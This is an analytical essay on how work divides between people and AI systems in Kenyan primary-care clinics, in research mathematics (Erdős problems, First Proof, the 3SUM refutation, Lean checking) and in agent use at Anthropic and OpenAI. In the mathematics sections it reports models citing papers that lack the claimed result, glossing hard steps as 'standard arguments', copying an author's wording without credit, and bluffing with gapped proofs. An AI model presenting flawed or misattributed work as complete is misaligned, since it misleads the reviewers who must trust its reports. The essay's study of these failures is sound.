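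Doctors from several countries then rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which group each came from. The main results cover March and April, after clinicians had a month to get used to the tool. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from the published reductions and the number of visits needed to avoid one error.

| Part of the visit | Fall in errors | Error rate without the tool | Error rate with it |
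| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| History and examination | 32% | 28% | 19% |
| Tests ordered | 10% | 35% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 35% | 29% |
| Treatment | 13% | 57% | 49% |

The tool therefore prevented about one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. The raters still found errors in the treatment in about half of the visits.

The raters often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. Their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.22 to 0.29, far lower than for sleep scorers. They also judged visits only from the clinicians' notes. AI Consult prompted clinicians to write more, and by the end their notes were typically 600 characters long, compared with 490 in the other group. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect better record-keeping rather than better care. This is most likely for history-taking, where errors fell the most.

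Patients didn't report a clear difference. When Penda telephoned eight days later, 3.8% of those who had seen a clinician with the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Fewer than 40% of patients answered. Whether patients sought care elsewhere is also an unreliable measure of quality. Those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to do so (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate ones (12.3%), presumably because some of the first group had wanted an antibiotic and got one.

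OpenAI paid for the study and several of its staff co-authored it, so a later trial that OpenAI neither funded nor helped to analyse is especially useful.

### What changed before clinicians acted on the warnings

In the first weeks, the warnings made little difference. Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved, which it called the "left in red" rate. This was 35% to 40% both for clinicians who could see the alerts and for those who couldn't. Penda's reviewers thought most of the alerts were good, so they looked for other reasons clinicians weren't acting on them.

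Some of the reasons were technical. Replies arrived too slowly when many clinicians used the system at once, so engineers cut the average wait to under three seconds. During testing, acknowledging one red alert could trigger a check of a half-written section, which produced another red alert. Penda also instructed the model not to ask for tests its clinics didn't have, and to be more lenient about missing details in a patient's history.

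An early design ran the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, which was too late because the clinician had already explained the plan and would have had to take it back. Some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, so Penda coached them to write them during the visit.

The remaining changes were social. A respected colleague at each clinic showed others how to use the tool, and managers went through real cases where an alert had helped. Each clinician saw their own left-in-red rate and how they ranked against colleagues, which surprised many of them. By the end, the rate had fallen to about 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it.

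The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4% in the first month to 13% afterwards. Korom and colleagues credit the coaching and incentives, and this seems likely. But the software also improved during the same weeks and clinicians gained experience, so the study can't show how much each contributed.

### The randomised trial of 2025

Another team, three of whom had co-authored the first study, tested AI Consult again from April to July 2025 with money from the Gates Foundation. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports the results. The team randomised 103 clinical officers and followed 9,691 patients for 14 days. The main outcome was treatment failure, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care and harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription.

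Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the direction of the difference because the two groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic, for example, had 329 patients with the tool and 24 without.

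The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, so it could have missed the effect of a tool that prevented one failure in ten. They estimated an effect between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients, which rules out a large benefit in these clinics over two weeks but not a small one.

Notes improved again. In 2,000 visits that experts reviewed, clinicians with the tool had about 70% higher odds of a better rating for their diagnosis and for their treatment plan. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes this as better decision-making. It may be, but clinicians could copy the model's suggestions into the record, so some of the improvement could come from text the model wrote. Prescribing of antibiotics for fever and treatment of high blood pressure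 did not clearly change. Antibiotic spending fell by an average of 15 cents per patient, while running the model cost four cents.

The trial gave clinicians no extra incentives to follow the advice. Together, the two studies support using the tool to catch errors in the record, but they provide only weak evidence that it makes patients healthier. GPT-4o was already an old model when the trial appeared, and a newer one might catch more errors.

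### Why the work divides well this way

A clinical officer may see a newborn, a pregnant woman and a man with chest pain within an hour, and can't keep every guideline in mind for all three. The model can check every record against the same written instructions, including the fortieth of a night shift. Each check is a separate request, as in abstract screening, so earlier patients don't affect it.

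AI Consult can't examine a patient, but it can prompt a clinician to make a check she might otherwise skip. Michigan Public (2026) describes a visit in which its prompt led a clinical officer named Njeri to listen to an infant's heart. She heard a whoosh, a sign of a possible heart defect, and a specialist confirmed it. Njeri said she would have missed it on any other day.

This arrangement also limits the harm from the weakness that McCoy's team found. If a model overreacts to an irrelevant detail while choosing the treatment, the patient gets the wrong one, but if it does so while checking, the clinician just reads an unnecessary warning and moves on. The clinician has usually written down a decision before the warning appears, much as a second reader should decide before seeing the first reader's answer.

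But the checker can only use what the clinician records, so it can't take a swollen calf into account if nobody has examined the leg. AI Consult could not have helped in three of the 12 safety incidents that Penda reviewed during the 2025 study, because either nobody had entered the necessary detail or the patient had left early.

### Alert fatigue

One unnecessary warning does little harm, but forty a day can cause alert fatigue, where people start ignoring warnings, including the important ones. Clinicians in the 2025 study complained of it, and Penda's staff saw it during testing whenever they set the threshold for a red alert too low.

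The model gave 155,450 responses in the 20,589 visits with the tool, or between seven and eight per visit. Only red alerts opened a window, because clinicians would probably have learned to close the windows unread if every response had opened one. Even so, at least a third of visits began with a red alert. Clinicians spent a median of 16.4 minutes attending to a patient with the tool and 13.0 without it. For someone seeing 20 patients a day, 3.4 extra minutes each would add more than an hour. The later trial found a median of 11 minutes in both groups, so the delay may depend on how closely clinicians follow the advice.

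A warning is only worth an interruption if it separates bad decisions from good ones. Korom and colleagues compared the model's final colour with the errors that doctors found:

| Final colour | Diagnosis wrong | Treatment wrong | Tests wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red | 46% | 68% | 29% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% | 33% |
| Green | 21% | 34% | 31% |

The colours were useful for diagnosis and treatment but did not reliably indicate whether clinicians had ordered the right tests. Based on these figures, Penda could stop interrupting clinicians about tests with very little loss, which would leave them more patience for the other alerts.

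People disregard good advice for reasons besides fatigue. In the 2026 trial, six Kenyan family doctors reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The doctors thought the clinician's choice was unjustified in 716 cases. So in at least 521 cases (716 minus the 195 with full compliance), they thought the clinician was wrong to ignore some or all of the advice. The clinicians may have been tired of alerts, short of time or confident in their own view, but the counts don't show which.

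### When clinicians stop checking for themselves

The opposite danger is that clinicians come to rely on the tool to notice mistakes. So far, Penda's clinicians have more often ignored good advice than followed bad advice, but a green tick makes it easy to stop checking. Penda added the tick because an early version showed nothing when the model had no concerns, and clinicians waited in case a warning was coming. But doctors found a wrong diagnosis in a fifth of the visits that ended in green, and wrong treatment in a third. Red alerts need checking too, because the family doctors considered 4% of them unsafe or inappropriate to some degree.

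Some evidence suggests that clinicians learned from the tool instead. The share of visits in which the model's first response to any part was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, and stayed at 45% to 50% among the others. Clinicians with the tool may have been practising better medicine, or they may have learned what to write to avoid alerts. Nobody took the tool away afterwards to find out whether the improvement lasted.

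Agweyu and colleagues cite a study by Budzyń and others of Polish specialists who had begun using AI to spot growths during bowel examinations. In examinations without the AI, the share in which they found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28% before they started using it to 22% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall. Still, Bainbridge's argument about control rooms would predict a fall. The result is worrying for Penda because an internet failure could leave clinicians without their AI checker at any time, and Korom told TIME that "we probably wouldn't want our clinicians to be completely without this".

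Penda could already measure the risk by running the model silently for a few randomly chosen shifts and comparing clinicians' unaided records with their records from before they had the tool. But hiding alerts could endanger patients. During the 2025 study, a young adult with chest pain died after seeing a clinician in the group without the tool, and the silent model had raised several red alerts. A safer test would hide each alert until the clinician had finished the plan, then show it before the patient left the room.

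## Open mathematical problems

A mathematician can leave a problem unfinished for ten years and still pass on something useful, whereas a clinical officer has to treat a patient the same day. *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* describes Yuen's 2016 theorem about games for two players who can't communicate but share entangled quantum particles. Yuen proved that if the players can't be certain of winning one round, their chance of winning n rounds at once falls at least polynomially as n grows, but left open whether it falls exponentially. At 100 rounds, a chance of 1/n would be 1%, while a chance of 0.9ⁿ would be about 0.003%. Anyone who took up the problem later knew which question was left to settle.

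A model that fails to prove a result may still return what looks like a complete proof but has a gap. The reader then has to find the gap before learning anything about the problem.

### A stated obstacle and a hidden gap

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) includes a good example of a partial result, from the mathematicians Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov. Some biased coins each have a chance p of landing heads, and their weights add up to 1. The question is whether the chance that the heads weigh at least p in total is always at least p. The answer is no when p is just above one third. For example, with three coins of equal weight and p = 0.34, one head weighs only 0.333, so at least two heads are needed, and the chance of that is about 27%, below the required 34%.

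Milojević and Sudakov suspect that the answer is yes for p up to one third, but they proved it only up to 10⁻⁴⁶. They explain that their proof uses a weak form of a conjecture that is almost 40 years old, and they suspect that reaching one third would be about as hard as proving the full conjecture. Knowing this, other mathematicians can decide whether to work on the conjecture or look for a proof that avoids it.

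*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) includes a model's answer about the divisors of whole numbers. The answer relied on a "classical result" that in almost every whole number, each prime factor beyond a certain point exceeds the product of all the smaller ones. The model cited a 1976 paper by Galambos for this result. The Galambos paper exists but doesn't contain the result, and a reader would have to get hold of the paper to find that out.

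### 700 problems from Erdős's collection

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of questions, and Thomas Bloom maintains a public database of them. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, took 700 that the database listed as open and gave them to Aletheia, a research agent that Google DeepMind built on its Gemini models. Most of the answers did not survive checking:

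| Stage | Number left |
| --- | --- |
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Candidate answers after the AI's own checks | 212 |
| After a first round of human checks | 27 |
| Correct answers to the question Erdős meant | 13 |
| New solutions | 4 or 5 |

The researchers counted 63 answers as technically correct, under a third of the candidates, but 50 of these answered a reading of the question that Erdős had not intended. A valid proof can be useless if careless wording gives the question an easy answer.

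The last row gives two numbers because the count changed. The study's abstract describes five solutions as seemingly novel, after the researchers found that a sixth was a rediscovery. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, published days later, counts four. Somebody had already published solutions to the other problems. One of the problems, which Erdős posed in 1980, was nearly identical to a question in a 2012 exam for Chinese school students hoping to join their country's olympiad team.

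Checking took a lot of work relative to what it produced, with about 50 candidate answers to review for each new solution. If a first reading takes an hour and each of the 27 remaining candidates takes an expert a full day, the total is about 430 hours, or roughly 100 per new solution. These times are only illustrative, and they leave out searching the literature for earlier solutions, which the researchers found especially difficult. The researchers also warn of "subconscious plagiarism", where a model reproduces an argument from its training data without identifying the source.

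Aletheia's own checks spared people from reading answers to the other 488 problems. But 13 out of 700 is not a reliable measure of the share of open problems that the system could prove. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that the 13 include solutions found in the literature as well as new proofs, and that nobody had independently confirmed that all 700 problems were open. Feng and colleagues concluded that the problems they resolved had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult.

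### The value of returning nothing

Aletheia uses a generator to write a solution, a verifier to check it for flaws, and a reviser to try to repair them. The cycle repeats until the verifier approves a solution or the system reaches a preset limit. If it reaches the limit, it can report that it has failed.

The developers separated the verifier because the model recognised flaws that it had missed while writing. They suggest that it may have missed them because training rewards bluffing, as ordinary test scoring rewards guesses, or because a long reasoning trace lends misleading support to a wrong answer. Failed traces tend to be long, so a verifier that doesn't have to read them has an obvious advantage.

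How far a mathematician can trust an answer from Aletheia depends on the problem:

| Problems | Share answered | Accuracy of the answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Olympiad level | 29 of 30 | 98.3% |
| PhD-level exercises | under 60% | over 82% |
| Listed as open by Bloom | 212 of 700 | about 30% technically correct, about 6% as intended |

The Erdős run used a slightly different version of the underlying model, but that probably doesn't explain such a large drop. The verifier seems to have approved many more bad proofs when the problems were harder and less clearly stated.

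Aletheia's admissions of failure were clearly useful on the PhD-level exercises. Suppose it answers 60 of 100 problems and gets 49 right. If it had also returned a wrong proof for each of the other 40, a mathematician would have 100 proofs to check instead of 60, and the chance that a given proof was right would fall from 82% to 49%. Feng and colleagues report that the admissions of failure made their work with mathematicians more efficient.

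Aletheia had a harder test in February 2026 with First Proof, a project mathematicians set up to find out what AI systems can do without an expert's help. According to *First Proof* (2026), each of the ten questions came up in the research of a mathematician who had solved it but not yet put the answer online. Anyone could submit solutions during the week before the organisers released theirs.

*Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports that Aletheia returned solutions to six problems and nothing for the other four. Assessors therefore had no finished-looking proofs to check for the four it couldn't solve. InfoQ (2026) reports that Aletheia worked from the raw questions, without hints, and that experts judged six solutions publishable after minor revisions.

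An internal OpenAI model solved about five of the ten problems, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). But OpenAI says that people picked the best of a few attempts for some problems, so this score isn't directly comparable to a score of six achieved without that help.

Aletheia's self-checking wasn't perfect here either. It produced two versions of its answer to Problem 7. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes one as valid and the other as containing a well-hidden, fatal error about multiplicity. Another model, GPT-5.4, had difficulty stating the error precisely.

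Returning nothing is better than presenting a bad proof as correct, because it doesn't waste the mathematician's time. But it is much less useful than Yuen's partial theorem, because the mathematician has to start from the beginning without knowing which approaches the system tried or where they failed.

### Thirty referees and 39 solutions

The First Proof organisers ran the second round themselves, with four publicly available AI systems and ten new problems. Each system had up to 24 hours and no human help. Thirty specialists reviewed the solutions without knowing which system had written them. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or had only errors so small that a referee would trust any specialist to fix them without checking the correction.

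At least one system passed on seven of the ten problems. On two others, at least one solution might have been fixable with substantial work. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the best system got six or seven basically right. On Problem 5, about random change over time, one system's proof differed from the human one and impressed the referees. The three mathematicians who set the problem had needed four to five weeks to find their proof.

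Reviewing the failed attempts took referees a lot of work. The systems submitted 39 of a possible 40 solutions, and the missing one was due to a technical fault. Each submission had at least two referees, so there were at least 78 reports. At least eight of those were on Problem 4, for which all four systems submitted solutions but none made substantial progress.

Referees repeatedly noticed that the solutions covered routine steps in great detail and the hardest steps only briefly. Some solutions attributed a key claim to "standard arguments", or to papers that didn't contain it. A colleague needs nearly the opposite. Milojević and Sudakov's account of their coin problem gives the most detail on the hard part, because that is where someone else could help.

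Three systems solved Problem 2 by adapting its author's proof of an earlier result, which is a legitimate method. But several solutions borrowed the author's phrasing, terminology and labels without citing the paper. The organisers said they would have flagged a similar human submission for plagiarism.

### From obscure problems to central ones

Results improved quickly over the summer. On 1 August, OpenAI published an unreleased model's solutions to ten open problems, each with a computer-checked proof. Aaronson's *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* lists Yuen's problem among the ten. About a month earlier, Yuen had tried the problem on GPT-5.5, which made little progress.

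OpenAI also released 722 manuscripts from about 4,000 attempted problems, with no human authors listed. About half were unverified at release. If two referees reviewed each of those, as at First Proof, they would have to write more than 700 reports. In the Erdős study, people had to sort through 212 answers, so better models had not reduced the amount of checking needed.

The refutation of the 3SUM hypothesis in October shows what people can add after a model has found a proof. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. In the list 7, −3, 12, −4 and 5, for example, three numbers do, because 7 − 3 − 4 = 0. The usual method takes about n² steps for a list of n numbers. Decades of work had brought only slight improvements, so researchers hypothesized that no method could reduce the exponent below 2. They similarly hypothesized that finding the shortest route between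 every pair of points in an n-point network takes about n³ steps.

*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refutes both the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses. It lowers the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for APSP. The practical saving is tiny. For a billion numbers, n^0.0008 is about 1.017, so the new 3SUM method would save less than 2% of the running time even if each step took no longer than before. But many other results in the field had assumed that no such improvement was possible.

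The proof combines a new algorithm with older human work:

1. Known reductions turn 3SUM and the shortest-paths problem into questions about triangles in a network. A reduction is a method for solving one problem by way of another.
2. Answering the triangle questions amounts to multiplying two long, thin tables of numbers, called matrices, when only a small share of the results matters.
3. The new algorithm adapts a multiplication method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, leaving out operations that would only help to compute unwanted results.

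Most researchers had used these reductions as evidence that problems were hard. A fast method for the triangle problem would give a fast method for 3SUM, and nobody could find one for 3SUM, so the triangle problem was probably hard too. Once someone found a fast method for the triangle problem, the same reductions gave faster methods for 3SUM and many other problems.

An Anthropic employee asked an internal version of Claude to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions that relied on a related problem being hard, and Claude found the algorithm while working on this. It wrote 16 million tokens, or about 12 million words, without human input. Anthropic shared the algorithm with Alman and Vassilevska Williams in September under a confidentiality agreement.

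The two authors replaced one of Claude's reductions with known ones, which made the connection to earlier work clearer. They also turned the algorithm into a data structure that can answer questions not specified in advance, and used it to refute three further conjectures. Claude helped with the writing, the figures and checking details, but the authors take full responsibility for the paper. Another paper, *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026), followed the same month.

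People don't always report their obstacles either. Alman and Vassilevska Williams mention in a footnote that they had tried similar approaches with other algebraic identities, without success. That would have been useful to anyone else working on the problem, but it appeared in print only after the problem had been solved.

In early November, an AI system proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about quantum computers. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, 2026) reports that the startup Physical Superintelligence ran the system on a non-public Anthropic model and that the system found the proof on the third day. According to the theorem, a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about data with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer on most random inputs. Scott Aaronson, one of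 the two people the conjecture is named after, writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that a proof checker has certified the proof and that human experts have gone through it and understood it.

### What a proof checker takes over

The checker in both cases was Lean, a program that verifies proofs written in a formal language. A very short Lean proof looks like this:

`theorem swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := Nat.add_comm a b`

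The part before `:=` is the statement that adding two natural numbers gives the same result in either order. The part after it is the proof, which here uses a theorem from Lean's library. Lean checks that the proof establishes the statement. A research proof may need many thousands of lines, but Lean checks it all in the same way and would not accept "standard arguments" as a step.

Lean also lets an author write `sorry` in place of an unproved step, then checks the rest and gives a warning. *From Solvers to Research* describes an AI system called LeanMarathon that produced formal proofs of seven theorems connected with Erdős problems, with no `sorry` left in them. An incomplete Lean proof could be a good way for a model to hand over unfinished work, since a mathematician could see exactly which steps were missing. The proof would still need an explanation of what made those steps difficult.

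A Lean certificate relieves people of the most tiring part of checking a proof. A referee who reads 40 pages of algebra may miss a wrong sign on page 31, particularly if the first 30 pages were correct. With a certificate, the referee can instead read the formal statement and the definitions it uses, which are usually much shorter than the proof.

But someone does have to read the formal statements. In Lean, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, because natural numbers can't be negative. If the person writing a formal statement overlooks this, the statement may be true for a reason unrelated to the original question. Lean would accept a proof of it, just as it would accept a correct proof of one of the 50 misread Erdős questions.

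Even specialists can choose a formal version of a problem that fails to capture what they meant to ask. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open problems for testing AI, rejected an existing formal version of Vaught's conjecture. The conjecture is, roughly, that the number of countable structures satisfying a set of axioms can't lie between the size of the whole numbers and the size of the real numbers. The continuum hypothesis, a separate assumption that mathematicians can neither prove nor refute from the usual axioms, is that no sizes lie between those two. Anyone who assumes it can prove the formal version immediately, without learning anything about the structures.

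A certificate may also cover only part of a paper. For the 3SUM paper, Anthropic used an internal model to formalise the main results for whole numbers after the authors had finished writing. The certified theorems don't include the versions for arbitrary real numbers, so readers still have to check those in the ordinary way.

Language models can check proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose when no formal proof exists, though less reliably. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tested this on solutions from First Proof and added a preliminary step to check whether the proof addresses the assigned problem. The Erdős results suggest that this step is worthwhile.

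### Explaining a proof on video

Lean can confirm that a theorem is true without anyone understanding why, but mathematicians need that understanding to reuse the ideas in a proof. For example, Alman and Vassilevska Williams could extend Claude's algorithm only because they had identified which properties of the older identity made it work.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, changed its rules for 2027 because AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them, its programme committee says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*. Each submission now needs a video in which an author explains the work. Nobody may submit more than five papers, and submissions are public and carry the authors' names. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

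The two previous conferences received about 800 submissions each. The public list for 2027 showed 1,665 in November, even with the limit of five. Unless reviewers' total time has also doubled, they will have less for each paper. A video can help a reviewer decide which papers to read more closely.

A recorded explanation is a fairly weak test of understanding, because an author can read out a script that a model wrote. Answers to live questions would be harder to fake, but live questioning would take more of the reviewers' time. Making the recording public may do more to discourage careless submissions, since colleagues can watch someone explain a proof badly.

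### The jobs people kept and lost

The projects divided the work in quite different ways:

| Project | Who chose the problem | Who found the proof | Who checked it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Erdős problems | People | Aletheia, or earlier authors | Aletheia, then people |
| First Proof, second round | People | People first, then AI systems | Referees |
| 3SUM and shortest paths | Claude, during another task | Claude, using human reductions | The authors, then Lean |
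| Aaronson-Ambainis | People posed it | An AI system | Lean and human experts |

People no longer had to find the main argument, and for 3SUM they didn't have to suggest the target either. Lean took over much of the line-by-line checking, although a model often wrote the formal proof. People still decided whether a result was new and answered the intended question, connected it to other work, and explained it to colleagues.

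First Proof considers finding good conjectures and definitions at least as important as proving theorems, but offers no concrete proposal for testing whether AI systems can do it. People's role in this work may therefore look more secure than it is.

So far, people have mostly chosen to keep responsibility for the results. Mathematicians wrote the final versions of the papers based on Aletheia's results, even when the model supplied all the mathematics, because they believe authors must answer for everything in a paper. That includes giving proper credit to earlier work, which Lean can't check. OpenAI's 722 manuscripts show that a company can publish without any named person answering for the contents.

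A mathematician who works with a model will probably benefit most from asking it to explain any failure along with the proof. The model could label each step as proved, cited or missing, and describe what it tried for the missing ones. The mathematician should then check the hardest step first, because the First Proof referees often found the gap there.

The loss may be greater for people who are still learning. Yuen learned a lot of mathematics from the quantum games problem as a graduate student, and had always intended to return to it. The plant operators Bainbridge described lost their skills once a machine ran the plant for them. Mathematicians who judge whether a proof is new, or whether a formal statement matches the intended claim, mostly learned to do this by trying to prove things themselves.

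## Software and research work at Anthropic and OpenAI

Engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI now run several agents at once, whereas a mathematician checking a model's proof usually has one proof to deal with. The agents write code, run experiments and stop to ask what to do next. Both companies have published figures on this work, which are some of the most detailed evidence on how people cope with directing and checking a model that does much of a job.

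### Six agent hours for every employee hour

In October 2026, Anthropic published a study of its own staff, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). It reports that by August the company's agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Agents had overtaken employees only in March, according to *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

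The researchers drew on employment records, logs of AI use, calendars, message patterns, hiring assessments and a staff survey, and they interviewed 17 employees. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the study, explains how they counted hours. Agent hours cover only sessions an employee started and any helper agents those sessions launched. Employee hours are the number of staff multiplied by a 40-hour week, so the ratio would be lower if people work longer. The count leaves out waits of more than 30 minutes. If it includes shorter waits, some of the six hours are idle time.

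By the summer, engineers were also making about five times as many commits (saved sets of code changes) as in December 2025. An agent can split its work into many small commits, so the increase partly reflects how work is divided. The researchers also compared 192 engineers who had started using agents with 74 who hadn't, and the first group added much more code after starting. But the engineers chose when to start, and those with a lot of code to write may have started first.

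Agent-written code seems to have held up about as well as human-written code. The researchers compared agent-written and human-written code that the same person had committed to the same folder in the same month, and found that engineers later deleted or reversed the two kinds at similar rates. However, this measure doesn't capture faults that nobody has noticed yet.

Agents spent about 80% of the time in these sessions waiting for a person. In a 100-minute session with 80 minutes of waiting, an agent that worked twice as fast would save 10 minutes, while a person who replied twice as fast would save 40. Wilmers and colleagues therefore call human attention the bottleneck. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An agent that waits while its user is away costs very little,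 so 80% waiting might be sensible.

The waiting is harder to ignore when the agents interrupt people. One employee described "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention". Another compared them to children who sound equally desperate whether they want a juice box opened or have cut a finger.

Employees have responded by building tools to manage their agents, which is part of what the study calls meta-work. Meta-work also includes writing plans for agents, setting up one agent to review another and making dashboards that show what they are all doing. An automatic classifier was used to identify meta-work from one-line summaries of 2,000 chats with Claude. The share of chats classified as meta-work rose from 10% to 22%, and reached 29% among infrastructure engineers, but these figures don't measure how much of the working week it takes up.

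The median employee's meeting time also rose by 20% in a year. Part of the increase comes from the company's growth, but the rise was 16% even among technical staff who manage nobody.

### 424 hours of reading a week

Wilmers and colleagues estimated how long an employee would need to read everything their agents wrote in a week. They assumed that a token is 0.75 of a word and that people read 250 words a minute:

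hours = tokens × 0.75 ÷ 250 ÷ 60

An hour of reading therefore covers 15,000 words, or 20,000 tokens. The last column below works backwards from the published hours.

| Department | Hours to read a week's output | Share of a 40-hour week | Tokens this implies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% | 240,000 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% | 520,000 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% | 860,000 |
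| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% | 8.5 million |

As Hochstein notes, a week has only 168 hours, so an engineer couldn't read all the output even without sleeping. Reading for five hours a week would cover just over 1% of it.

Nobody needs to read all of an agent's output, which probably includes abandoned attempts and several versions of the same file. But the 424 hours are based on 250 words a minute, a pace for ordinary prose, and people read unfamiliar code more slowly. The figure is best taken as a sign of how selective an engineer has to be, and one who reads only 1% of the output needs a good way to choose what to read.

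### A company studying its own product

Anthropic sells Claude, so it benefits from a study that makes Claude look productive. The company released totals and charts but not the underlying records, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis. Anthropic also tripled in size within a year, which would have changed hiring, meetings and output even without agents.

Anthropic's staff aren't typical workers. They get new models early, and one described an "eternal pressure" to move fast and use Claude for everything. That pressure alone could produce a lot of agent hours. Wilmers and colleagues think other employers may later follow Anthropic's pattern. That's possible, but few employers have staff who helped build the tool they use.

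Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring, and said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles. They were Anthropic's customers speaking to Anthropic, so data from OpenAI, a competitor, are more useful as a check. In August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday. The figure for Anthropic's researchers was 19, but the two companies count differently, so the gap may mean little. In both companies' data, agents now work more hours than people.

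### Research tasks that agents finish alone

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often agents finish the research tasks that staff give them without anyone stepping in. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results:

| Task | Finished unaided in March | Finished unaided in October |
| --- | --- | --- |
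| Would take a person two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, the long computations that produce a model, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs a finished model for users.

Better agents may not account for the whole rise since March. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that the mix of tasks changed over the period, so researchers may also have learned which tasks to give the agents. That would be a gain for OpenAI, but another company adopting the same agents wouldn't see that gain immediately.

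The 35% figure is for unaided work. In OpenAI's earlier *Research acceleration* report (September 2026), over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that an AI classifier judged successful had needed at least one human intervention. The classifier left out tasks whose outcome it couldn't determine. A researcher who watches an agent and corrects it will therefore get more finished work than one who leaves it to work alone, but has to spend time watching.

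Is a 46% success rate good enough to be worth the trouble? Suppose a task would take a person t hours, the agent succeeds with probability p, and briefing the agent and checking its work take c hours. If a failed attempt is worthless, the person then does the whole task as well. The expected human time is:

c + (1 − p) × t

This is less than t whenever c is less than p × t. For a three-hour task at 46%, delegation saves time as long as briefing and checking take less than 83 minutes. For a six-hour task at 35%, the limit is 126 minutes, so delegating the longer task can save more time on average even though it fails more often. If the two kinds of work above also took three hours each, the limit would be 142 minutes for monitoring a training run and 45 minutes for serving code.

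The calculation assumes that the check catches every failure. A missed fault can waste far more than three hours. Some OpenAI staff complained about "AI slop", meaning plausible but poor work that someone has to sort out.

### What the easy and hard tasks have in common

Monitoring a training run means watching measurements that should follow a familiar pattern. If the model's error rises sharply, the agent can see it, and the usual remedies, such as restarting from a saved copy, are well known. The code that serves a model to users must return correct results quickly on particular hardware while thousands of people use it. A version that passes its tests may still fail under heavy load, and the cause may be in a part of the system that the agent never looked at.

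This suggests that agents do well when the goal is clear, feedback is quick and the necessary information is in front of them. That inference rests on two kinds of work, but Anthropic's engineers described much the same boundary a year earlier, when Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of them and interviewed 53. They delegated tasks that were self-contained, low in stakes, boring or easy to check. One praised Claude for work that takes much less effort to check than to do. The engineers kept design decisions and work that depended on unwritten knowledge of their team's code.

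How hard a task is for a person is a poor guide to this boundary, because a boring task can be long and a design decision can take ten minutes.

The 79% should be interpreted carefully, because most training runs are presumably healthy most of the time. If only one check in 20 involves a fault, an agent that always reports "no problem" is right 95% of the time but detects no faults. Before leaving a run to an agent overnight, a researcher should test the agent on old runs that went wrong to see how many real faults it detects. Monitoring tasks may also be shorter than coding tasks, which would make them easier regardless of their content.

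People at OpenAI still decide what to work on and whether to release a system, and in August high-level planning made up only a tiny share of what the agents wrote. It is unclear how long this will last, and one researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas. Staff who looked at a sample of ideas from GPT-6 Astra's development credited them to people, but staff said Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.

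### People and agents at 2, 8 and 32 hours

OpenAI's figures include no comparison with people doing the same task under the same conditions. METR made that comparison in 2024 with RE-Bench, a test made up of seven open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering, such as making a piece of code run faster. METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts from 61 human experts, then gave agents the same problems.

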